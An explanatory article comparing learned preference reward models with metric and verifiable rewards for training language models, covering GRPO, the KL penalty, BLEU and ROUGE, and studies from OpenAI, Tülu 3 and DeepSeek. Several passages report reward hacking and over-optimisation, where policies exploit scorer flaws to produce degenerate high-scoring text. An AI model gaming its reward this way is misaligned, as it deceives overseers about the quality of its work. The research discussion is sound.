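# Preference-trained reward models and direct metric rewards in reinforcement learning for language models

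## How a score becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving each output a numerical score for how good it is, then changing the system so that outputs with high scores become more likely. For a language model, the output is text, such as an answer to a question, a translation or a computer program, and the score is called the reward. Developers apply this training after a model has learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. From 2022 onwards it helped turn such models into chat assistants, and from 2024 into models that reason at length before answering.

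The score can come from a preference reward model or a metric reward. A preference reward model is a second model that learns from pairs of outputs for the same prompt, labeled to show which is better, and can then score any new output. A metric reward comes directly from a designed measure or check, such as a translation's overlap with a human translation or a test of whether the answer to a sum is right. The rest of the training procedure is mostly the same for both, so a developer can replace one reward with the other without changing much else. With either reward, any mistake in the score directly affects the training.

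### The training loop

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and training raises or lowers that probability. The model being trained is called the policy.

A round of training begins with a prompt from a stored collection, for which the policy generates one or more outputs. The scorer gives each output a reward. The algorithm then compares this reward with an estimate of the usual reward for the prompt, and the difference is the output's advantage. Finally the algorithm changes the model's parameters a little, and the next round starts from the changed policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the last step to a product:

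change in parameters ∝ advantage × direction that makes the output more probable

A positive advantage makes the output more likely in future, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero changes nothing. If all the outputs for a prompt earned between 7 and 9 points, training on the raw rewards would push up the probability of every one, even the poor ones, and the policy would learn to tell them apart slowly and with a lot of noise. Subtracting a typical reward from each score removes much of the noise without changing the average direction of the update.

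Ordinary training cannot use most of these scores, because it needs a measure that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Sifa, Bauckhage and colleagues (2022) note in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* that automatic metrics, like human judges, can only rate a finished text. Reinforcement learning needs only that rating. The signal is coarse, however, since one number covers an output that may run to thousands of tokens. In the simplest algorithms every token receives the same advantage, so rewarding a correct solution reinforces a muddled third line along with the rest.

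### Advantage within a group

The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the usual reward. For some years the standard choice was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which trains a further model, often as large as the policy, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek on a model for mathematics, introduced a cheaper method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt, 64 of them in DeepSeek's case, and lets the group supply its own yardstick:

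advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that a policy answers an arithmetic question four times and only the first answer is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The right answer lies 0.75 above it and each wrong answer 0.25 below. The average of the squared distances is (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4 = 0.1875, whose square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Dividing gives an advantage of about 1.73 for the right answer and about −0.58 for each wrong one. The update makes the first answer considerably more likely and the other three somewhat less so. (Software that divides by three instead of four when averaging the squares gets 1.5 and −0.5.)

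*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) explains that with rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage of a right answer is the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. If three answers in four are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 0.58. A single right answer in sixteen gets 3.87. Rare successes therefore get the strongest push, and the paper warns that some of them are lucky guesses without sound reasoning. A variant of the algorithm leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which lowers the advantage of the single success in sixteen to 0.94. It is not settled whether this is an improvement. Lambert points out that it also reduces the weight on the hardest prompts, where the one correct output may be the most useful thing the policy has produced.

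Under this formula, adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the advantages. Rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do rewards of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99. A difference of 0.01 can therefore affect training as much as a difference of 1 if all the rewards in the group are close together. This is harmless unless the small differences are noise in the scorer.

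If all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. The prompt therefore contributes no reward signal, whether the policy got every answer right or every answer wrong. Such groups are common with right-or-wrong rewards, and as a policy improves, more of its prompts produce only correct answers.

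*DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that deals with this by drawing extra prompts and keeping only the groups with both right and wrong answers, until the batch is full. This step raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, from 42 to 50. It was the last of several changes the team added one at a time, so the eight points are its effect on top of the others. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists OLMo 3 among the other systems that filter similarly.

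Later results make the benefit look less general. A group must be mixed to provide a signal, but having more mixed groups does not guarantee more learning. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a filter that chose prompts by their predicted difficulty raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting. Accuracy rose significantly in four of the five settings where the candidate prompts were hard for the model (average predicted success below one half), and in none of the seven where they were easier.

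Preference reward models rarely have this problem. Their scores are decimals that almost never tie, so nearly every group yields non-zero advantages. Those advantages may not track quality, however, and the algorithm cannot detect whether they do because of the rescaling just described.

### The KL penalty

A policy that chases a score without restraint can drift into text that earns high rewards and reads badly. The usual restraint is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the model that the policy started from. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then aims to maximise

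average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, taken over outputs that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models are identical. The penalty is the divergence multiplied by a number β, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. If the policy has become twice as likely as the starting model to produce a certain output, the logarithm is 0.69, and with β at 0.1 the output's reward falls by about 0.07. Some algorithms subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO in its original form includes it as a separate term in the training objective, with β at 0.04 in the DeepSeek experiments.

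Sifa and colleagues tested the penalty in a small case, training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the scorer. Without the penalty, the policy easily reached high rewards, but its text became less natural, as measured by the probability that a language model without this training assigned to it. With the penalty, the policy earned somewhat lower rewards but stayed fluent.

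Not all developers use the penalty. *DAPO* omits it, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway, and Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have switched it off. These developers mostly base rewards on checks of a final answer. It seems reasonable to see the penalty as protection against a faulty score, and to expect developers to rely on it less when they trust the score more.

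### Scores from comparisons

For many tasks, such as explaining opportunity cost clearly, nobody can write a program that checks the output, but people can usually say which of two outputs they prefer. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers collect these judgements. A worker sees a prompt and, most often, two outputs, then picks the better one and sometimes rates on a scale how much better it is. Each judgement becomes a trio of a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output.

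To turn choices into scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of a judge preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), which is about 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Allowing for disagreement in this way is necessary. According to Lambert and colleagues, accuracy on the older collections of human preferences tops out at 60 to 70% because the people who labelled the pairs did not agree with each other.

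The preference reward model itself is typically a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an output and returns one number instead of a next token. Training minimises the pairwise loss

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

over all the pairs, using the natural logarithm. When the model scores the chosen output 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it had the two the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss would be 1.31, and with equal scores it is 0.69. Each training step widens the gap in the direction of the label, with a strong correction where the model was wrong and a weak one where it was already confidently right. This basic form of the loss uses only the direction of each choice and discards any record of how strong the preference was.

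The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 points to every score would change none of the predictions. A score of 2.3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the training pairs don't determine how scores for different prompts compare. This suits GRPO, which subtracts the group's average and so removes any constant added to all the scores for a prompt. *DeepSeekMath* cites this match as an advantage of GRPO.

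### Scores from designed measures

The oldest metric rewards count shared words. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, compares an output with a reference, a text known to be good. For each length from one to four words, it computes the fraction of the output's word sequences (n-grams) that also occur in the reference, counting a repeated sequence no more often than the reference contains it. The score is the fourth root of the product of these four fractions, reduced by a brevity penalty if the output is shorter than the reference.

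The output "the committee will meet on Friday" has a BLEU score of about 0.51 against the reference "the committee will meet again on Friday". All 6 words of the output occur in the reference, as do 4 of its 5 two-word sequences ("meet on" is missing), 2 of its 4 three-word sequences and 1 of its 3 four-word sequences. The product 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.33 is about 0.133, and its fourth root is 0.60. The output has six words and the reference has seven, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 7/6), or 0.85. The BLEU score is 0.60 × 0.85.

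"The committee will meet again on Monday" scores 0.81, although it gives the wrong day. "Members next convene on Friday" scores 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. BLEU's designers meant it for averages over a whole test set, where such errors partly cancel out, but a reward must be computed for each output separately.

ROUGE, a similar measure from 2004 that researchers use mainly for summaries, instead measures how much of the reference appears in the output. In the example, the output contains 6 of the reference's 7 words and 4 of its 6 two-word sequences, for scores of 0.86 and 0.67. Another version is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

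Other checks mark an output right or wrong. An exact-match test extracts the final answer from the output and compares it with the known one. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of the same book, gives the example of summing the prime numbers below 20. Any reasoning is allowed, and a short program gives a reward of 1 if the answer in the marked place is 77. Unit tests check code by running the policy's program on inputs with known results. A function for Fibonacci numbers, for example, has to return 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. Usually all the tests must pass for a reward of 1, though some developers give partial credit. A reward of this type is called a verifiable reward, and the program that computes it is called the verifier.

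Exact matching can reject a correct answer written in a different form, so developers sometimes adapt the task to suit the check. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite its mathematics problems so that every answer was a whole number. Where the original answer was an expression such as (a + √b)/c, the new problem asked for a + b + c, which a program can compare without recognising different ways of writing the same formula.

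### From word overlap to verifiers

Researchers began to use n-gram metrics as rewards around 2016, first in machine translation and then in image captioning and summarisation. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) traces this to a mismatch between training, where models learned to predict the next word of a given text, and evaluation, where researchers used BLEU or ROUGE to score text the models had generated. Training on the metric removed this mismatch but also produced clumsy text with high scores, a problem that metrics comparing meaning instead of wording reduced. Learning from comparisons developed separately. It started in 2017 with game-playing and simulated robots, was applied to language models in 2019 and to summarisation in 2020, and became widely known with ChatGPT in 2022. The Tülu 3 project gave verifiable rewards their name in 2024, and OpenAI's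 o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made them a standard part of training soon afterwards. As Lambert acknowledges, several groups had already been training language models on the correctness of their answers since 2022.

### Three separate choices

Metrics and reward models both take in a text and return a number, but researchers in the two fields have had little contact. Gehrmann counted citations and found that fewer than 10% crossed from one field to the other. Perhaps for this reason, people often treat "reward model or metric" as one choice when it is three.

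The scorer can be a trained model or a fixed formula. A trained scorer can learn from comparisons between outputs or from absolute scores, where each output has its own label. The labels can come from people or from a program. Four scorers show how these choices combine.

| Scorer | Trained or fixed | Learns from | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Fixed | Nothing | None (but a person usually wrote the reference) |
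| COMET | Trained | Absolute scores | People |
| Human-preference reward model | Trained | Comparisons | People |
| Mathematics reward model trained on checked answers | Trained | Absolute scores (right or wrong) | A program |

COMET is a learned metric that predicts the quality rating a person would give a translation. It counts as a metric reward when a policy trains on its scores, because there is no separate preference model, but it has more in common with a preference reward model than with BLEU. *DeepSeekMath* used a mathematics model that is called a reward model and built like one, but was trained without human preferences. A rule checked the answers to a set of problems, and the model learned from the results to score new solutions.

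The choices are also independent of each other. Lambert describes reward models that learn from right-or-wrong labels one answer at a time, but a developer could instead pair each right answer with a wrong one for the same problem and train with the pairwise loss. People can rate outputs one at a time as well as compare them. Another language model can also supply the labels, a middle ground that many developers now use.

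An experiment that compares a human-preference reward model with BLEU changes three things at once: whether the scorer is trained, whether it uses human labels, and whether it learns from comparisons. If the preference model performs better, the result alone does not show which of these differences produced the gain. To isolate the effect of the comparisons, an experimenter would have to train two otherwise identical scorers on judgements by the same people about the same outputs, one using ratings and the other using pairwise comparisons.

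## The case for learning the reward from human preferences

People can often tell which of two texts is better without being able to write down a formula for quality. A developer training a policy to write summaries wants them to convey the original well, but ROUGE counts the words they share with a human-written reference summary. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, call such measures "rough proxies for what we really care about". A model trained on people's choices can learn some of what they look for, even if they cannot explain it.

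A trained reward model also works without a reference answer, so a policy can train on prompts for which nobody has written a good one. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used Reddit posts, whose writers often add a short summary. Filtering left about 288,000 usable posts, but only about 123,000 had a summary that met the team's standards.

The quality of the references also limits a metric reward. A summary that improves on the reference in different words gets a lower ROUGE score than a copy of the reference. This matters because many references are not excellent. In CNN/DailyMail, a widely used collection of news articles, the references are the highlights from the news sites, and OpenAI's labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to those highlights.

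Much of the evidence for this case comes from two studies of summarisation, published in 2019 and 2020. Both are now dated. The models were small, the competing reward was ROUGE with a single reference, and later work complicates their conclusions.

### ROUGE against human ratings

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) first checked how well the usual metrics matched human judgement of individual summaries. They used ratings that Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) had collected for *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. The data covered 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles, with four system summaries and one reference summary for each article. Five crowd workers rated each summary on a three-point scale from −1 to 1, and Böhm and colleagues treated the average rating for overall quality as the true score.

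The study measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two scorers put the summaries in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences, reached 0.26. The versions of BLEU ranged from 0.26 to 0.32. The best of the twelve metrics, which compared numerical representations of the two texts' meaning, reached only 0.33.

The top of the ranking matters most in reinforcement learning, because the policy will imitate whatever scores highest. Böhm and colleagues called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked among the best two of the five. Of the summaries ROUGE-2 classed as good, 41% were good, and it missed more than half of the good ones. No metric reached 50% in either precision or recall. At most two summaries in five could be good by this definition, ties aside, so random picks would have been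 right no more than 40% of the time. ROUGE-2 may have done slightly better than chance.

However, the ratings were an imperfect test of ROUGE, which mainly measures content. Chaganty and colleagues asked workers about fluency, redundancy and overall quality, and explicitly left the choice of content for future work. A fluent summary of the wrong facts could therefore get a high rating from the workers and, correctly, a low ROUGE score. The low correlation reflects both errors in the metric and a difference in what the two scores measured.

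### Good at ranking systems, poor at ranking outputs

Researchers had used ROUGE for fifteen years by then, with some justification, since its scores often put whole summarisation systems in roughly the same order as human ratings did. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) describes the two calculations behind these different results. For the system-level correlation, researchers average each system's scores over all documents, then correlate the metric's averages with the human averages. For the summary-level correlation, they correlate the metric's scores with the human scores within each document, then average those correlations.

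Averaging a metric's scores over many articles removes much of its random error. Suppose that system A's summary of an article is always 4 points better than system B's, and that the metric adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points to every score. The error in the difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 14 points, and the metric orders a single pair correctly only 61% of the time. Over 500 articles, the standard deviation of the error in the average difference falls to 14.1 / √500, or about 0.6 points, so the same metric practically always ranks A above B.

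A training algorithm such as GRPO compares several outputs that one policy wrote for the same prompt, so it depends on how accurately the reward ranks single pairs of outputs. Böhm and colleagues concluded that ROUGE "severely misleads" systems that train on it. The correlation alone does not fully support this conclusion, because random errors also partly cancel over many training steps. Errors that always favour the same kind of output do not cancel when averaged over either documents or training updates.

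Chaganty and colleagues found such an error in question answering. They had people judge 1,455 different answers from several systems and compared the judgements with ROUGE-L, the version of ROUGE based on the longest series of shared words. The systems' average scores tracked human judgement well, but for individual answers from one system the correlation was 0.31. People judged 94% of the 304 answers scoring above 0.5 to be correct, but also 71% of those scoring below 0.5, so a low score was much less informative than a high one. One system defined onomatopoeia accurately but scored 0.23 because its wording differed from the reference. Another answer scored 1.0 for repeating a reference that was itself wrong.

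The metric's errors thus fell mostly on good answers. Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, had found a similar pattern in short descriptions of restaurants and hotels. They compared 21 automatic measures with crowd workers' ratings of 2,460 outputs. The word-based metrics' correlations with the ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 for outputs that people rated as uninformative, but barely reached 0.2 for average and good outputs. A metric with this weakness can help a poor policy improve but then give it less and less guidance as its outputs get better.

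Even at the system level, ROUGE's good reputation depended on which systems researchers compared. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) reports weak correlations with human ratings even for rankings of models. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) restricted the calculation to pairs of systems whose ROUGE scores differed by the small amounts that new papers usually report, and the correlation fell to nearly zero. Earlier estimates had included many pairs of a very good and a very bad system, which are easy to tell apart.

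Language-model judges, like word-counting metrics, can agree with people better on the ranking of systems than on single pairs of outputs. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested five language models as judges on 4,000 pairs of outputs with human votes. On single pairs, the median judge's agreement with people was 0.22, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The median ranking of the nine systems had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human ranking, meaning that it put 30 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order. A developer who reads that any scorer "correlates well with human judgement" therefore needs to know whether this refers to single pairs or to rankings of systems.

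### A reward learned from 2,500 ratings

Böhm and colleagues then trained their own scorer on the human ratings. Its inputs were the article and the summary, without a reference summary. They tried several ways of turning text into numbers, and the best used BERT, a language model from Google, with a small trainable network on top.

They also tried two training objectives on the same ratings. The regression loss is the squared error between the scorer's prediction and a summary's average rating. The preference loss trains the scorer only to predict which of two summaries has the higher rating, using the same formula as preference reward models. Each article has five summaries, which make ten pairs, and tied pairs don't contribute to the preference loss.

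| Scorer | Spearman correlation with human ratings | Share of its "good" picks that were good |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.26 | 41% |
| BERT scorer, regression loss | 0.487 | 54% |
| BERT scorer, preference loss | 0.505 | 56% |

Most of the improvement over ROUGE-2 came from training a scorer on human ratings at all, even with a regression loss. Switching to a pairwise preference loss added 0.018. Böhm and colleagues claim that the preference version was statistically significantly better than the other designs and the metrics, but not better than the same design trained with the regression loss. The small gain was at least consistent, since the preference loss raised Spearman correlation in all six of their neural designs, by between 0.007 and 0.059. It raised Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their order, in four designs and lowered it in two. A better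 order is expected, because the preference loss trains a model to get the order right.

This study comes close to isolating the effect of comparisons, but the researchers derived every pair from workers' separate ratings of the summaries. The result therefore bears on the choice of loss and leaves open whether people judge more accurately when they see two outputs side by side.

A better scorer is useful only if it produces a better policy. In their cleanest test of this, Böhm and colleagues took an existing system that selects sentences from an article and passes them to a second model for rephrasing. Its designers had trained the selector with ROUGE-L as the reward. Böhm and colleagues retrained it with their learned reward and asked three readers to rate both versions' summaries of 20 articles. The average rating was 2.20 with the learned reward and 1.75 with ROUGE. Readers rated the learned-reward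 summary higher for 15 articles and the ROUGE summary higher for 3. Six of the ROUGE summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the learned-reward summaries. As expected, the version trained on ROUGE had higher ROUGE scores.

Twenty articles is a small sample. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0057), so its direction is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size could easily be quite different on other articles. The new system also still depended partly on the references when it ran, because the researchers stopped each summary at 1.2 times the length of its reference. They did this to match the length of the original system's summaries, which makes the comparison fairer.

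A second test, with five readers and 30 articles, compared three systems that only extract sentences. The system with the learned reward received an average rating of 2.52, against 2.27 and 1.66 for two systems trained on ROUGE. The systems also differed in design, and the top-rated one received a bonus for choosing an article's opening sentences, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the reward. The test does show that ROUGE can disagree with readers' judgments, since the system they rated lowest had the highest ROUGE scores of the three.

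### Sixty-five thousand comparisons

In a far larger OpenAI study a year later, Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained reward models on them, and used these models to train policies with PPO and a KL penalty. Their main models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The summaries included some by the posts' original writers and some by successive policies, and the team trained new reward models as it collected more comparisons.

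Stiennon and colleagues put much of their effort into the labels. In an earlier project of this kind, the labellers had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor, and the policy had learned to please the labellers. The method always carries this risk, because a preference reward model can be no better than the judgements it learns from. To reduce it, the team trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and checked the labellers' choices throughout. In a sample of pairs, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

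People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate references, the figure was 43%. Summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter policy beat the references about 65% of the time, even after a statistical correction for their greater length. These results show that a policy can write summaries that people prefer to the ones it first learned from. They are not a comparison of preference rewards with metric rewards, because the models trained only to imitate had no reinforcement learning.

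The comparison with ROUGE had two parts. In the first, the researchers drew pairs of summaries from a single model and measured how often each scorer agreed with a labeller about which was better. GRPO makes similar comparisons during training.

| Who or what picks the better summary | Pairs from a model trained by imitation | Pairs from the policy trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A second labeller | 71% | 60% |
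| Reward model | 70% | 62% |
| A rule that picks the longer summary | 57% | 56% |
| ROUGE | 57% | 50% |

On pairs of summaries from the better policy, ROUGE predicted labellers' preferences no better than chance, and worse than the rule of picking the longer summary. This fits the earlier finding that word-based metrics are least reliable on good outputs. The reward model still agreed with labellers 62% of the time, even though the policy had trained on its scores and could have learned to exploit its errors.

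The reward model's accuracy also fell by about 7 points, roughly as much as ROUGE's, but it stayed useful because it started higher. Agreement between humans fell from 71% to 60% (give or take about 6 points), so part of the decline must come from the pairs themselves. When both summaries are good, people agree less often about which is better, and this limits how often any scorer can match their choices.

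Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward model on CNN/DailyMail, on which it had not been trained, because learning from the same labellers and the same sort of posts used to evaluate it might have given it an unfair advantage. On CNN/DailyMail, the model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, compared with about 55% for ROUGE. Two labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

### Small edits and close calls

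Reward models trained on human preferences can detect small improvements in a summary. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve existing summaries with as few changes as possible. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher in 82.8% of cases, and other people, who did not know which version was edited, preferred it in 84.1%. In one case, replacing "a guy" with "my ex" raised the score by 0.69. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a predicted two-in-three chance that people would prefer the new version.

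In another test, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that whoever had done something now had it done to them. The reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. Metrics that count matching words are poorly suited to catching this kind of error. If the reference is "the landlord sued the tenant", the false summary "the tenant sued the landlord" contains all of its words and 3 of its 4 two-word sequences, for ROUGE scores of 1.0 and 0.75. The true summary "the landlord took the tenant to court" scores 0.8 and 0.5.

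Both tests show that a reward model can respond to a change of a few words when it alters the meaning. But a small change in wording can make a large difference in quality, and people agreed on the edited summaries 84% of the time, so most of those cases were fairly clear. When two good summaries from one policy were close in quality, the reward model agreed with a labeller 62% of the time, as the table shows. That is better than ROUGE and about as good as a person, but still a noisy signal for any single pair.

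When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the shorter version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Longer summaries won more often in its training pairs, and the model had apparently learned to favor length even when the shorter summary was better. In another check, it scored a post's title above the same title repeated twice in only 58% of cases, though the choice would be easy for a human reader. A reward model can thus detect subtle changes in meaning but miss an obvious defect if its training pairs contained few defects of that kind.

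### Optimising ROUGE and optimising a reward model

The second part of the comparison tested what happens when a developer optimises for each score. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N, in which a model trained only by imitation writes N summaries of a post and the experimenter keeps the one the scorer rates highest. A larger N means stronger selection. The model's parameters never change, so the method isolates the effect of the scorer from the details of the training algorithm. The researchers tried N up to 2,048 and measured how often labellers preferred the selected summary to the reference.

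Selecting summaries with any of the scorers improved quality at first. With ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with any of the three reward models tested, one of which was an earlier version trained on less data. Best-of-N selection seems to be a fair substitute for training here, since the team found that it produced summaries similar in quality to those of PPO-trained policies at the same average reward.

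Part of the result follows from how ROUGE works. A summary with a perfect ROUGE score is a copy of the reference, so a labeller choosing between the two will pick each half the time. Perfect selection by ROUGE would therefore give a preference rate of 50%. A reward model has no such limit, because its score can keep rising after a summary becomes better than the reference. ROUGE's disadvantage in this experiment depended on the quality of the references, which were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts.

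Another limit of reward models is over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier version of their reward model to train a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties. People liked the summaries better at first, but with more optimisation their preference fell while the reward model's predictions kept rising. Lambert attributes over-optimisation to the fact that a reward model is at best correlated with the performance developers want.

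The paper includes samples from a policy at a KL divergence of 250 from its starting model, compared with 14 and 18 for the final policies, which used a KL penalty of β = 0.05. Most of the samples describe somebody as acting "stubbornly", whatever the post is about. They consist of misspelt complaints and often end with a plea such as "pls halp". The gist of the post is still just recognisable. The reward model's training pairs contained no text of this kind, and its high scores for these samples were not based on human judgement.

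### One ordinary reference

The two studies support learning a reward from people over using ROUGE with one reference of ordinary quality. They are weaker evidence on preference rewards and metric rewards in general, because each compared a trained scorer that used human labels with a fixed formula that used none. Where Böhm and colleagues measured the effects separately, human ratings accounted for most of the gain and pairwise comparisons for little. Neither study tested a learned metric such as COMET, which is also trained on human ratings, as a reward with a good reference.

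The single reference probably hurt ROUGE a good deal. *References Matter* (2025) took articles for which several people had written summaries and scored each person's summary against the others. The scores for a single article typically spanned about 35 points on ROUGE-1, which counts single words, while the outputs of twenty summarisation systems spanned fewer than 20. The choice of reference can therefore affect a score more than the choice of system. ROUGE needed between five and ten references to rank systems as consistently as BERTScore, a metric that compares meanings, did with one.

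More references also brought metrics closer to human ratings, but only for systems from 2017 to 2019. For recent language models, the extra references made no difference or slightly lowered the already weak correlation. A fairer test in 2020 would probably have narrowed the gap between ROUGE and the reward models. It is less clear that more references of the same sort would help now, since policies often write better summaries than the people who wrote the references.

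Better references may improve a metric more than additional ones. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) examined XSUM, a news summarization dataset whose references often contain claims that the article does not support. Systems with higher ROUGE-L scores against these references had lower human ratings for faithfulness. When the researchers used summaries by freelance writers as references, the relationship became much more positive. They describe the study as initial, and it concerns averages over systems, so it does not show that ROUGE can pick the better of two outputs. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) uses model-written references because, in ratings it cites, summaries by large language models averaged 4.5 out of 5 and the original references averaged 3.6.

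Böhm, Stiennon and their colleagues did not have such references. *BLEUBERI* (2025) reports that, with high-quality references, even BLEU agrees with people on general instructions as well as strong reward models do.

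## The case for rewarding the metric directly

ROUGE worked badly as a reward for summaries because sharing words with one ordinary reference is a weak sign of quality. For some other tasks, a program can check exactly what the developer wants. It can compare an answer to an equation with the known solution, or run tests on a function. Supporters of metric rewards see no reason to train a reward model to estimate what a program can check.

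Proponents also point to practical advantages. A scoring program needs little compute and gives the same output the same score every time. Developers can read its code to see what earns a reward. It needs no preference pairs, and it doesn't add a second neural network with weaknesses the policy might exploit. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives this last reason for using rules wherever possible, describing them as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation".

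In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes preference training as teaching taste with a learned judge, and verifiable rewards as teaching judgement with a program. But a reward computed by a program can also be misleading. Verma mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### Thirty thousand checkable prompts

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) published the data, code and training recipe for a family of chat models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The last stage of the recipe used verifiable rewards on 29,946 prompts. A quarter were school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset, and another quarter were competition problems from the MATH dataset. The other half were instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as writing exactly three paragraphs.

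For the word problems, the program took the last number in the output and compared it with the known answer. Each constraint had its own check. A correct output earned 10 points and an incorrect one earned 0. An output that reached the length limit unfinished received a penalty of 10 points.

By then, the policy had already been trained to imitate example answers and trained on preference pairs with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which doesn't need a separate reward model. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores after each training stage show how much that stage added.

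| Benchmark | After imitation | After preference training | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval (checkable constraints) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Average of 12 benchmarks | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |

Verifiable rewards improved all three skills they targeted, but the preference stage had improved each of them more, including mathematics. The comparison somewhat favours the preference stage, which came first and so had more room for improvement. Some other scores fell slightly in the verifiable-reward stage, with safety dropping from 87.2 to 85.5. The team chose which version of the 8B model to release by its results on MATH and IFEval, so the gains on those two are probably slightly inflated.

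The effect varied with model size. The 70-billion-parameter model gained less than a point on MATH and IFEval and nothing on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5. The 405-billion-parameter model's MATH score had fallen from 63.4 to 59.9 during preference training, then rose to 67.3.

Tülu 3 still used a reward model. Lambert and colleagues got their best GSM8K results when they initialized PPO's value model, which estimates expected reward, from a preference reward model. They advise against adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward, because this made the results noisier.

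### Rules for reasoning, preferences for the rest

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a much larger use of the same idea. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, which went straight from next-word prediction to reinforcement learning without imitating worked solutions. Its reward was the equally weighted sum of two rule-based scores, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places.

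The rules checked mathematical answers against known ones, programs against test cases and multiple-choice science answers against the correct option. The team left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, so the choice of verifier also limited what the policy could practise.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. At each step it wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total, and a program scored each one. People could not have judged so many, so the alternative to a program would have been a trained reward model. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

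DeepSeek gave two reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks. In large-scale training, it had found these models vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of doing better work. Retraining the reward model to fix those flaws would also take a lot of computing power and complicate the training process. Both reasons apply to any trained reward model, including one trained on right-or-wrong labels, and not just to those trained on preferences.

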